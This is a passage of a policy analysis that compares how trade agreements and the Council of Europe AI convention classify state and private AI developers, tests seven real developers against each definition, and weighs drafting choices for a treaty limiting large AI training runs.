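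The answer could change if the ministry were involved in the original training. Suppose it paid a tenth of the cost and had its records included in the data, and the company then sold the finished model to everyone. Article 3 has no rule for work with two purposes. A party might treat the whole training run as done on the ministry's behalf, or only the parts the ministry specified, but it would be hard to separate the ministry's share from the rest of a trained model. A standard subscription is easier to classify, despite the reference to procurement, because a company that sells a ministry the same product as everyone else is not acting on its behalf in any ordinary sense.

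The convention's test for private companies is roughly the kind that China wanted in its second WTO dispute with the United States. It suits mixed companies better than an entity test would, but someone has to find out who the company did each piece of work for.

A signed contract makes that easy, but an informal instruction does not. The Council of Europe's explanatory report covers cases in which public authorities delegate their responsibilities to private actors or "direct them to act", which resembles entrustment or direction under the SCM Agreement. But the convention has no facts-available rule and no court of its own, and parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Another party would therefore have little chance of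 proving an informal instruction.

### Security, defence and research

The convention's exceptions mostly do not depend on who the developer is. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the explanatory report says this holds "regardless of the type of entities" carrying them out. The exception therefore covers both an intelligence agency and its private contractor. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

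A government gains nothing under this exception by moving a project from an agency to a company, but it may gain by describing the project as security work. According to the explanatory report, however, a system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for the civilian ones, and so does ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake. The convention therefore applies when the police use a face-recognition system to find burglars, but it need not apply when the security service uses the same system to find foreign spies. The party itself makes the first decision about which uses count as security.

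The convention does not cover matters of national defence. This exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The convention therefore leaves out a state laboratory that builds models only for the army, as does the CPTPP's SOE definition.

The convention also does not cover research and development until a system is "made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, under the explanatory report it should in principle comply, including in its design and development. A company could therefore have to account for choices it made while its research was exempt. But Article 3 does not specify whether a model is "available" when only the developer's own staff use it, so a company could keep its most capable model for internal work and argue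 that it was still research.

| Provision | Actor or activity? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full application | Both. Everything a public-law body does can count, but a private actor's work counts only if it uses official powers or acts for an authority. | The party applies the convention. |
| Other private actors | Actor | The party chooses how to address the risks. |
| National security | Activity | The party need not apply the convention, whoever does the work. |
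| National defence | Activity | The convention does not apply. |
| Research and development | Activity, and the stage it has reached | The convention does not apply before the system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. |

This is an awkward model for a treaty about dangerous training runs, which would have to cover the research stage and probably military projects. The Council of Europe was writing a human-rights treaty, and most of the harms it had in mind, such as unfair decisions about benefits or asylum, happen when someone uses an AI system.

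### The argument over private companies

A Council of Europe committee negotiated the convention between June 2022 and March 2024, according to EU Monitor. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part, as did the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The United States led the governments that wanted coverage of private companies to be optional, while the European Commission pressed for the treaty to cover them.

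The EU and the United States each had practical reasons for their positions. The EU was finishing its AI Act, which regulates companies directly, so a treaty that covered companies would have required little new EU law. The United States had no comparable federal statute. Supporters of an optional rule could also argue that a treaty without the United States would miss many of the leading AI companies, though if the United States joined on these terms, the treaty might still require little of those companies.

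Article 3 is a compromise between the two positions. Every party has to do something about private companies, but it can decide what. The draft that went to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, already contained this division in nearly its final wording.

Ævarsdóttir (2024) reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that the Assembly's legal affairs committee welcomed the draft in April 2024 but said it strongly believed that legal regulation was necessary. That is hard to reconcile with allowing voluntary measures for companies. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, records the Assembly's regret that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP warned that this could leave a significant loophole. The Council of Europe's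 governments nevertheless kept the division between public and private actors when they adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

The critics were right that the convention protects people less reliably from companies than from ministries. But American pressure probably does not explain the whole division. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. Human-rights treaties bind states, which answer directly for what their own authorities do and must also protect people from others. Lawyers who work with such treaties are used to separating these two duties. But that tradition does not require letting each government choose between the convention's principles and measures of its own, which looks more like a concession made to reach agreement.

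### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The convention had ten signatories on its first day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Albania became the 21st in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The 21 are 15 of the organisation's member states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. No EU member state has signed separately.

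The convention has only two ratifications. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November showed no more. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Because the EU is not a member state, at least two of the three remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if those three came before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

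By 23 October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would treat private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

| Signatory | Date | Choice for private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the convention's main obligations |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
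| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply the main obligations through the AI Act |

Bosnia had made no declaration by then, so it had to choose when it ratified five days later. The United States and Britain can wait to choose until they ratify. The United States has only signed, so the convention's entry into force would not bind it to either option.

These choices determine how much depends on the words "acting on their behalf". If the company with the welfare contract were Norwegian, Norway would apply the same main obligations to the company's work for the ministry and for banks, so there would be little reason to argue about which was which. In Ukraine, the classification could decide whether the convention's principles or a voluntary code governed the work. The EU's position is closer to Norway's, but its declaration refers to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available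 or use them, and does not mention those that only train them.

China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

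## Seven AI developers tested against each definition

A wholly state-owned laboratory could count as a private actor under the Council of Europe's convention, but would probably be an SOE under both trade agreements. The classification of real developers also varies by definition. None of these seven clearly counts as part of the state under every definition: Humain in Saudi Arabia, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, China Telecom's AI company, Zhipu and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and OpenAI in the United States.

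Under the WTO test, a developer is a public body if it has governmental authority. The CPTPP test is based on shares, votes and board appointments, and the USMCA adds control through a minority stake. The Council of Europe's convention covers public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf. Most of the results are hypothetical, because none of the five countries belongs to the CPTPP and only the United States belongs to the USMCA. At the WTO, the classification would matter only if the developer supplied something, such as cheap computing time, to a company that exports goods.

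### Humain's two state shareholders

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco took 49 per cent through a subsidiary and PIF kept 51 per cent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and adding computing and AI assets.

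Humain is not quite wholly state-owned, because Aramco has outside shareholders. The Saudi government and PIF held about 97 per cent of Aramco after a share sale in 2024, so private investors indirectly own a little over 1 per cent of Humain.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, became Humain's chairman at its launch. PIF and Aramco will both oversee Humain's growth plans, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). The number of directors each may appoint is not public.

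Humain easily meets the ownership and voting tests, but the CPTPP's revenue exemption would still excuse it from most of the chapter. A company loses the exemption only after three years of revenue above the threshold. Humain started in 2025, so it cannot lose the exemption before 2028, however much it earns.

### A research institute and a telephone company's subsidiary

Abu Dhabi's government set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020 as the applied-research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council, which directs the emirate's research policy. TII trains the Falcon models and lets anyone download them. US patents list it as a "Sole Proprietorship LLC", a limited company with one owner, so its legal form is less obviously public than its role. The council sells products through other companies, including AI71, which it launched in 2023. TII does not publish its accounts,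 so the split between public funding and contract income is unknown.

China Telecom founded its AI company, which develops the TeleChat models, as a wholly owned subsidiary in November 2023. At the end of 2024, a group wholly owned by the central government held about 64 per cent of China Telecom, which is a listed company. If the AI company still has no other shareholders, the state has an economic interest of about 64 per cent in it but controls all of its votes. There are no public figures for how much the AI company sells to outside customers or how much work it does for its parent at cost.

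### DeepSeek's state investors

DeepSeek relied on its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund until 2026, when it raised money from outside investors twice.

Investors in DeepSeek's first funding round got an economic interest but no votes, had to keep their shares for five years and did not expect board seats. The only exception was a national AI investment fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly, with votes and no lock-up, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. The fund held about 0.28 per cent and the other investors' joint vehicle about 8.52 per cent, according to registration records from July 2026 (东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026)).

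State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round, compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to details relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

Registration records reported on 20 November 2026 show that the second-round vehicle holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)). If ownership of the vehicle follows the money, the state investors' 27 per cent share of it gives them about 4.7 per cent of DeepSeek. The national fund's original stake, now diluted to about 0.23 per cent, brings the total to roughly 5 per cent. China Mobile, one of the largest state contributors, has about 1.3 per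 cent of the company.

The state's total share of DeepSeek depends on who counts as a state investor. The battery maker CATL is privately owned, but the European Commission classified it as a public body in the electric-car case. Including CATL and its affiliated funds would add nearly 3 percentage points. The state's share would still be less than a tenth, and much of CATL's stake came from the first round and carries no votes.

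It is not publicly known whether the second-round investors can vote or appoint directors. DeepSeek is a private company with no routine disclosure duties, and it never announced its first round. One of the best public sources on that round was a filing by a luggage maker with an indirect stake of 0.0114 per cent (AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, 2026).

The extent of DeepSeek's government work is also unclear. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the evidence is not public.

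### Zhipu's more open register

Zhipu has more public records because it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. A team led by Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded it in 2019, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). In June 2026 it changed its English name to Z.AI.

The stock-data service etnet listed the chairman, Liu Debing, as the largest shareholder in January 2026, with 20.82 per cent. According to the company's announcement of its shareholder meeting, 智谱's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), Liu held only about 0.2 per cent in his own name in June. Adding the unlisted shares of three partnerships to his own gives exactly the number etnet attributes to him. Counting only the shares in Liu's name would miss nearly all of his interest, and a government could also hold shares through partnerships.

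Some state investment is visible. A fund linked to China's national social security fund held 1.5 per cent in June, and JSC International Investment Fund held about 2.7 per cent in January. JSC's main state backers include Beijing funds for AI, information technology and green energy (罗, 2026, *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有*). Huakong Technology Transfer, which is associated with Tsinghua, a state university, held about 3.5 per cent.

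Together these investors hold less than 8 per cent of Zhipu. The state's total share is probably higher, because investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also bought into the company in March 2025. But it would have to be several times larger to give the government a majority.

The June announcement lists nine directors but not who nominated them, so it is unclear what appointment rights, if any, the state has. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, alleging that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu disputed this.

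### Mistral and OpenAI

The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's September 2025 funding round and took about 11 per cent of the company. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also took part, but the announcement did not disclose the size of its stake or any special rights. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets it and several public research bodies use Mistral's models. France Travail, the public employment service, is a civilian customer.

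OpenAI said after its October 2025 restructuring that its non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Fundraising since then will have changed those percentages. The foundation has the right to appoint the company's whole board. OpenAI listed no US government stake. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, bought shares in 2024, but a foreign state's investment does not make OpenAI part of the US government.

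In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype AI tools for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Two months later, the agency that handles federal purchasing arranged for other agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency.

### Results

The table treats each country as if all four sets of rules bound it. "Not shown" means that public evidence does not establish that the developer has governmental authority, though it may still have it.

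| Developer | State's known position | WTO | CPTPP | USMCA | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | PIF 51 per cent, Aramco 49 per cent (November 2026) | Not shown | SOE, mostly exempt until at least 2028 | SOE, with a similar exemption | Probably private, except in work for public authorities |
| TII | Arm of a government research council (2020) | Probably a public body | Probably not an SOE | Probably not an SOE | Public authority, or acting for one |
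| China Telecom's AI company | Subsidiary (2023) of a listed firm about 64 per cent state-owned (end of 2024) | Public body on the US Commerce Department's approach | SOE if mainly commercial | SOE if mainly commercial | Probably private, except in work for public authorities |
| Zhipu | Named state-linked holders under 8 per cent (January and June 2026) | Not shown | Not an SOE | Probably not an SOE | Private, except in any work for public authorities |
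| DeepSeek | State investors about 5 per cent (November 2026) | Not shown | Not an SOE | Probably not, but shareholder rights are not public | Private, except in any work for public authorities |
| Mistral | Bpifrance stake of undisclosed size (September 2025) | Not shown | Not an SOE | Probably not an SOE | Acts for authorities under some contracts, with defence work excluded |
| OpenAI | No US government stake listed (October 2025) | Not shown | Not an SOE | Not an SOE | Acts for authorities under some contracts, with defence work excluded |

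### Why TII escapes both trade agreements

TII has closer ties to a government than any of the other developers, but it would probably fall outside the SOE definitions in both trade agreements. An SOE must be mainly commercial, and TII does not seem to be, since it does research for its government and gives its main models away.

AI71 belongs to the same government council and sells AI products, so it is probably an SOE, unless the revenue exemption applies. The agreements would then cover the company that sells applications but not the institute that trains the models.

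The WTO test gives nearly the opposite result. The US Commerce Department argued that India's government had created its iron ore miner to perform a governmental function. That argument fits TII at least as well, since the council makes research policy and TII carries out part of it. TII's legal form may be a problem under the Council of Europe's convention, because a limited company is not normally an entity of public law. But TII would then be doing most of its research on the research council's behalf, so the convention would still apply in full to the models it has released.

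The coming CPTPP accession talks with the United Arab Emirates may soon give TII's position some practical importance.

### State ownership without a clear governmental function

The evidence that the Saudi state controls Humain is very strong. State entities hold all the shares and the prime minister has chaired the board, which is more than Commerce had on India's miner when it lost in 2014. Evidence that Humain performs a governmental function is missing. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists its products as an Arabic language model, a chat service, a line of computers, business software and data centres, all of which private companies also sell.

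An investigating authority could answer that PIF created Humain to carry out the government's plan to diversify the economy away from oil. This founding-purpose argument is weaker for Humain than for the miner or TII. India's miner extracted publicly owned minerals, while Humain buys chips and rents out computing time. If helping to diversify the economy were enough to give a company a governmental function, many Saudi hotels would have one too.

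The US Commerce Department would probably classify China Telecom's AI company differently in an investigation, even though it does a similar business to the Saudi company. Commerce could rely on its 2012 analysis of state-owned Chinese companies and would not need to show that the AI company itself does anything governmental. Nobody has prepared a comparable study of the Saudi state, so the difference could be mainly due to Commerce having spent more time on China.

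Neither company looks like a public authority under the Council of Europe's convention, because both appear to be ordinary companies in law. The two trade agreements lead to a different result because they count shares and votes that the government holds indirectly.

### Private companies with military customers

OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department does not change the company's result under three of the tests. Building tools for a ministry does not give a company governmental authority, and the influence a government has as a large customer does not count under either trade agreement.

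The contract does matter under the Council of Europe's convention, because a company that builds a prototype to a ministry's order is acting on the ministry's behalf. But the convention excludes matters of national defence. OpenAI said the work could range from cyber defence to improving how members of the armed forces and their families get health care. The convention presumably excludes the cyber defence but may cover software that books medical appointments, even if both are part of the same contract.

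The $1 subscriptions are for a standard product, so selling them does not make OpenAI act on an agency's behalf.

Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces raises the same problem. Its work for France Travail would be covered if Mistral adapts a model to the service's needs. But the distinction between state and private actors matters less in France, because the EU chose to apply the main obligations to both.

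### How one new fact could change the results

Humain is preparing for a possible share listing, although Arab News reported in September 2026 that the company had announced no size or timetable. If Humain issued new shares equal to only 2 per cent of the existing number, PIF's stake would fall from 51 to 50 per cent, and it would lose its majority.

If new investors instead bought 20 per cent of the enlarged company, PIF would have 40.8 per cent and Aramco 39.2. Humain would clearly remain an SOE under the USMCA, which counts indirect holdings together. Under the CPTPP, the result would depend on whether a panel added the two shareholders' votes together, as it probably should when one government controls both. The listing would not affect the WTO result, because it would not change what Humain does.

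Zhipu plans to list in Shanghai and issue new shares worth up to 8 per cent of its enlarged capital. If a single state fund bought them all, the state-linked holdings identified above would rise to only about 15 per cent, and Zhipu would still not be an SOE under the CPTPP. It could become one under the USMCA if the fund also got the right to set Zhipu's budget for training models. Even then, its low revenue would probably exempt it for some years. It earned 724 million yuan (roughly $108 million) in 2025, well below the CPTPP's threshold.

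A US government stake in OpenAI might also change the company's status less than people would expect. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The same terms at OpenAI would not make it an SOE under either agreement. A much smaller stake could make it one under the USMCA if it came with the power to decide what OpenAI trains. If Congress instead gave OpenAI the legal power to license other companies' models, that would be good evidence of governmental authority at the WTO. OpenAI would also be a public authority under the convention whenever it used that power.

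TII would probably become an SOE if it began to earn most of its income by selling access to Falcon at prices it set, even with the same owner, staff and models.

### What public evidence cannot settle

DeepSeek's result under the USMCA is the least certain of those based on ownership. The agreement sets no minimum stake, so even the national fund's fraction of a per cent would be enough if it came with the power to direct important matters. No public information suggests that it does, but the shareholder agreement is not available. Bpifrance's rights at Mistral raise the same question, though a small public investor in a large funding round usually has few special powers.

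A prospectus would make DeepSeek easier to test against the definitions, because it should disclose the company's main shareholders and any special voting arrangements. DeepSeek has begun preparing for a Shanghai listing and aimed to file in 2026, according to AsiaOne.

The ownership of TII and China Telecom's AI company is reasonably clear, but financial evidence is missing. An inspector would need to know how much of their income comes from outside customers and whether they set their own prices.

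The WTO results would be the hardest to settle by publishing more documents. A Shanghai listing would not reveal whether an official had told DeepSeek which models to build, and Zhipu's count of 445,843,090 shares does not help answer that question either. In a trade case, an investigating authority that got no answers to its questions could use the facts-available rule and might classify DeepSeek as a public body on much the same evidence that now leaves the question open.

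## Choices for drafting an AI treaty definition, and the limits of the trade analogy

Governments in subsidy cases argue that their companies are private, and the rules of evidence are designed for that claim. An AI treaty might give the same governments a reason to call their developers public. A trade definition copied into the treaty could then help the states it was meant to restrain.

### One company and two opposite claims

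Suppose a government owns most of the shares in a company called Tarn Models, but the founders hold most of the votes. Tarn rents computing time cheaply to chip designers, and one designer with annual sales of $40 million saves $2 million a year. If Tarn is a public body, an importing country could charge a duty of 5 per cent on that designer's chips. The government will therefore want Tarn to be classed as private. It will point to the founders' votes and may keep quiet about any meetings between them and ministers.

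Now suppose an AI treaty limits the size of training runs but exempts state developers. The same government will want Tarn to count as a state developer. It will point to its shareholding and hand over the minutes of every meeting. If that fails, it can pass a law giving Tarn a public mission. The founders may well help, because the exemption would let them train a larger model than their competitors.

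The main danger in a subsidy case is that the government will hide evidence that it controls a company, whereas under an exemption the danger is that it will create such evidence. Board seats and public missions are easy to arrange when the government and the company both want them. In the Indian mining case, the Appellate Body required proof that the government had used its control over the company, not merely that it had control. This requirement would be more practical under an exemption than it was in trade, because the government would have the proof and be glad to supply it.

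Other governments would also behave differently than they do in trade, where steelmakers who lose sales press their own government to bring a case. Under an exemption, the governments best able to challenge a false claim about Tarn may have exempt laboratories themselves, and may prefer to avoid close scrutiny.

| Rule | Label the government wants for Tarn | Likely abuse | Safer starting assumption |
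|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on subsidised exports | Private | Hiding its influence | None, since the authority must prove its case |
| AI treaty that exempts state developers | State | Creating signs of control | Private |
| AI treaty that binds only state developers | Private | Hiding its influence or working through contracts | State, once there is some evidence of control |

A government that made both claims at once would have to explain the contradiction. If it declared Tarn a state developer to escape the training limit, a foreign investigating authority could cite the declaration in a subsidy case. This would discourage only a few false claims, because an unlimited training run is worth much more than avoiding a 5 per cent duty on some chips.

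### Time, remedies and revenue

Slow rulings are tolerable in trade law because a duty can offset a subsidy long after the government has paid it. China complained about US duties in 2012 and did not learn until 2022 how much it could retaliate. The delay was bad for its exporters but did nothing irreversible. But a duty cannot undo a training run. Once a model exists, people can copy it, and a ruling years later that its developer was private after all would not remove the copies.

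Training a large model may take months, but a run just over a treaty's limit could take much less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would take about a week.

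Construction would not delay a determined government for long either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre build took around four months, and recommends that countries give the same period of notice before leaving an AI agreement. A treaty whose rules depend on who owns a developer would therefore have to settle the developer's status before training starts, whereas WTO panels have only ever had to settle a company's status after the conduct in dispute.

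Trade agreements also measure a firm's size by revenue, which does not suit AI. Under the CPTPP, a state firm is exempt from most of the rules if its revenue was low in any one of the previous three years. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 17* is less generous to fast-growing firms, dropping its main duties only if turnover was below 400 million SDRs in all three years. But both agreements would exempt a laboratory that spent billions on computing and sold nothing.

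### What to count

Ownership is the easiest criterion to check, and it would quickly settle a case like Saudi Arabia's Humain. It gives a poor answer for Tarn, because the government owns most of the company but cannot choose what the company trains. A test of governmental function would cover research institutes such as Abu Dhabi's TII, which the trade agreements probably miss. But the US Commerce Department has treated upholding China's "socialist market economy" as a governmental function, which shows that the test can cover almost every state firm if the function is defined broadly enough.

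Control is closer to what an AI treaty needs to establish, which is who can start or stop a training run. The EU's agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, adds to the usual 50 per cent tests any "equivalent degree of control" under the company's governance rules, according to the Brazilian government's *Empresas Estatais*. This might cover a government with 40 per cent of the shares and broad powers under the company's statutes. It would probably not cover a ministry that dictates by contract which models a company trains. An AI treaty could define control more broadly, as the government's ability to decide, by any means, what the developer trains. For an exemption, the government should also have to show that it has actually made such decisions.

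Drafters then have to choose between classifying the whole developer and classifying each of its activities. The Appellate Body classified the whole entity in the second China case. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, whose text appears in MFAT's *State-Owned Enterprises*, instead covers only the commercial activities of mixed firms.

The better choice again depends on the label's legal effect. If the label brings extra duties, classifying the whole developer is simpler and harder to evade. If it brings an exemption, the treaty should exempt particular training runs, because otherwise a developer with one small state project could claim the exemption for everything it sells.

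If the definition uses a percentage of shares as a sharp cutoff, a company like Humain could cross it by issuing a small number of new shares. The cutoff matters less if it only triggers a rebuttable presumption, as in the US–Singapore agreement.

Computing power is a better measure of a developer's size than revenue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so the same threshold covers more and more models. Meanwhile, the MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. A developer that needs 10²⁴ operations now could match the result two years later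 with a ninth as many. The second trend is more worrying for a treaty about dangerous abilities, and it is a reason to let a technical body lower the threshold without a new treaty.

### Who has to prove what

Whoever benefits from a label should generally have to prove that it applies. If the treaty exempts state developers, the government would have to show that Tarn is one. If the treaty binds only state developers, the government would have to show that Tarn is private, at least once another country had produced some evidence of state control. Pauwelyn's proposal for the WTO works in much the same way.

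The objection to this presumption is that the absence of control is hard to prove. A treaty can reduce the problem by listing the records that are enough to rebut the presumption, so that an independent developer does not have to prove that no minister ever gave it instructions.

The MIRI draft presumes that any developer, state-owned or private, is trying to create superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without authorisation. Inspectors therefore need evidence of the training run but not of anyone's intentions. This presumption is easier to justify than one about state control, because a developer can avoid it by keeping to the limits but cannot make its government answer questions.

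### Evidence, lists and decisions

Evidence also has to arrive in time. The CPTPP's two rounds of written questions can take 90 days, long enough for those 1,600 chips to finish about a dozen forbidden runs. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's governing council then orders a challenge inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

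Inspectors can examine a data centre's chips but may learn little about who gave the orders. The draft's whistleblower protections would help more with that, because they offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from reporting violations. An owner-based treaty could extend the same protections to anyone who reports that a minister runs a supposedly private laboratory.

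Governments could avoid some arguments by naming developers in the treaty. The WTO's procurement agreement, which opens government purchasing to foreign bidders, uses lists of public bodies that each member has negotiated. An inspector can check a name quickly, but a list misses any laboratory founded after the negotiations. A list also gives governments room to do political favours. A footnote in the *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018) protected companies of Khazanah, a Malaysian state investment fund, from dispute settlement for two years, which would be a long exemption in AI.

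A list is safer for an exemption, because an unlisted laboratory gets no exemption. If listed entities take on duties, the treaty also needs a general definition, or a government could avoid those duties by founding a new company that isn't on the list.

Lists also need a rule for changes of ownership. *The Definition of Covered Entities under the GPA* notes that, under the procurement agreement, a member can propose to remove a body once government control or influence over its covered purchases has been "effectively eliminated". That is a good model for duties, because a government could not end them just by selling some shares. An exemption should end on the day the government loses control, even midway through a training run. Otherwise a government could start an exempt run and sell the laboratory before the run finished.

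Someone has to decide these questions quickly. In trade, an agency of the complaining country decides first, which is fast but hardly neutral. The MIRI draft gives the decision on violations to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. A technical body could instead make a provisional decision within days and pause the training run, and an independent panel could review the decision afterwards. The pause should continue during any appeal, because at the WTO a losing government has been able to stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

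### Treaties that leave out the owner

Drafters can avoid most of these choices by not labelling entities as state or private. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) requires each state to destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any others in a place under its jurisdiction or control. A government therefore cannot escape this duty by transferring its stockpile to a private company at home, or by moving it abroad while keeping ownership.

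The convention treats the chemical industry in a similar way. Each state must ensure that anyone on its territory uses toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, so companies answer to their state, which answers to other governments. How closely inspectors watch a plant depends mainly on which of three lists its chemicals are on, with the strictest rules for the first list. States must also make the convention's prohibitions part of their criminal law, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority for the CWC. The United States did so with a statute in 1998.

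The EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. *Recital 24* confirms that this covers both public and private entities. An army laboratory and its contractor get the same treatment, so neither gains by changing its legal form.

But they may gain by changing the stated purpose. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the exemption does not mention. A system's purpose can also change later. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators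 can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. An exemption based on purpose could damage a treaty on dangerous training runs as much as one based on ownership.

Several draft AI agreements base their rules on computing power instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft bars each government from exceeding the training limit or allowing anyone in its jurisdiction to exceed it. Data centres can remain privately owned, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a monitored facility.

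Under these drafts, inspectors no longer have to uncover hidden control, but they do have to find hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding secret facilities is the first task to become unworkable as the computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more but may miss smaller ones. An owner-based treaty has the same serious weakness, because inspectors cannot classify the owner of a laboratory they have not found.

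### The objection from secret state programmes

Governments may accept the same training limit for everyone and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Under the MIRI draft, facilities that are sensitive for national security may have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. According to the draft's commentary, other countries might see this as unfair.

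The objection shows that a treaty may need two kinds of inspection, but not that it needs to define a state developer. A private contractor can run a secret site, and a state university usually has little to hide from inspectors, so sensitivity is a better test than ownership. But it is easy to abuse, because a government could call all its data centres sensitive. A treaty could limit the number of sensitive sites in each country and specify that the label changes only how inspectors check a site, not how much its owner may train.

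### Two clauses and two hard cases

The first clause is for a treaty that exempts some state projects:

> A training run is exempt only if a Party proves, before the run begins, that it decides what the developer trains and that it ordered this run. Until then, the developer is presumed to be private. The exemption ends when the Party's control ends.

Suppose Tarn's founders have already planned a large training run. The government buys the right to choose what Tarn trains, then orders that same run. The clause does some good, because the government's shares alone would not have been enough for an exemption. But the government can now truthfully prove everything the clause requires, so the run is exempt.

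The drafters could add that only the government may use the resulting model. That would give the founders less reason to cooperate, but it would not deter a government that wanted the model for itself. Only a limit on the exempt runs would help with this, because the government really does control the run and a better definition cannot solve the problem.

The second clause has no owner-based rule:

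> No Party may carry out a training run above the limit, or allow one anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Inspectors may check every site capable of such a run. At a site that a Party declares sensitive, they may use less intrusive methods if these give equal assurance.

The hard case is an army data centre that a private contractor runs for code-breaking. The parties might argue for months about whose site it is under the first clause, but that question does not matter under the second. Inspectors could measure the site's electricity use and network traffic from outside, so the army would keep its secrets.

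Those measurements may not distinguish code-breaking from training. The MIRI draft would then require the operator to switch the AI chips off until inspectors had a method that worked. Few armies would agree to that, and a government might reject the whole treaty over it. The second clause is still better for a treaty about dangerous training, because the remaining dispute is about what the chips are doing. Engineers can work on better ways to measure that, whereas they have no way to measure whether Tarn belongs to the state.
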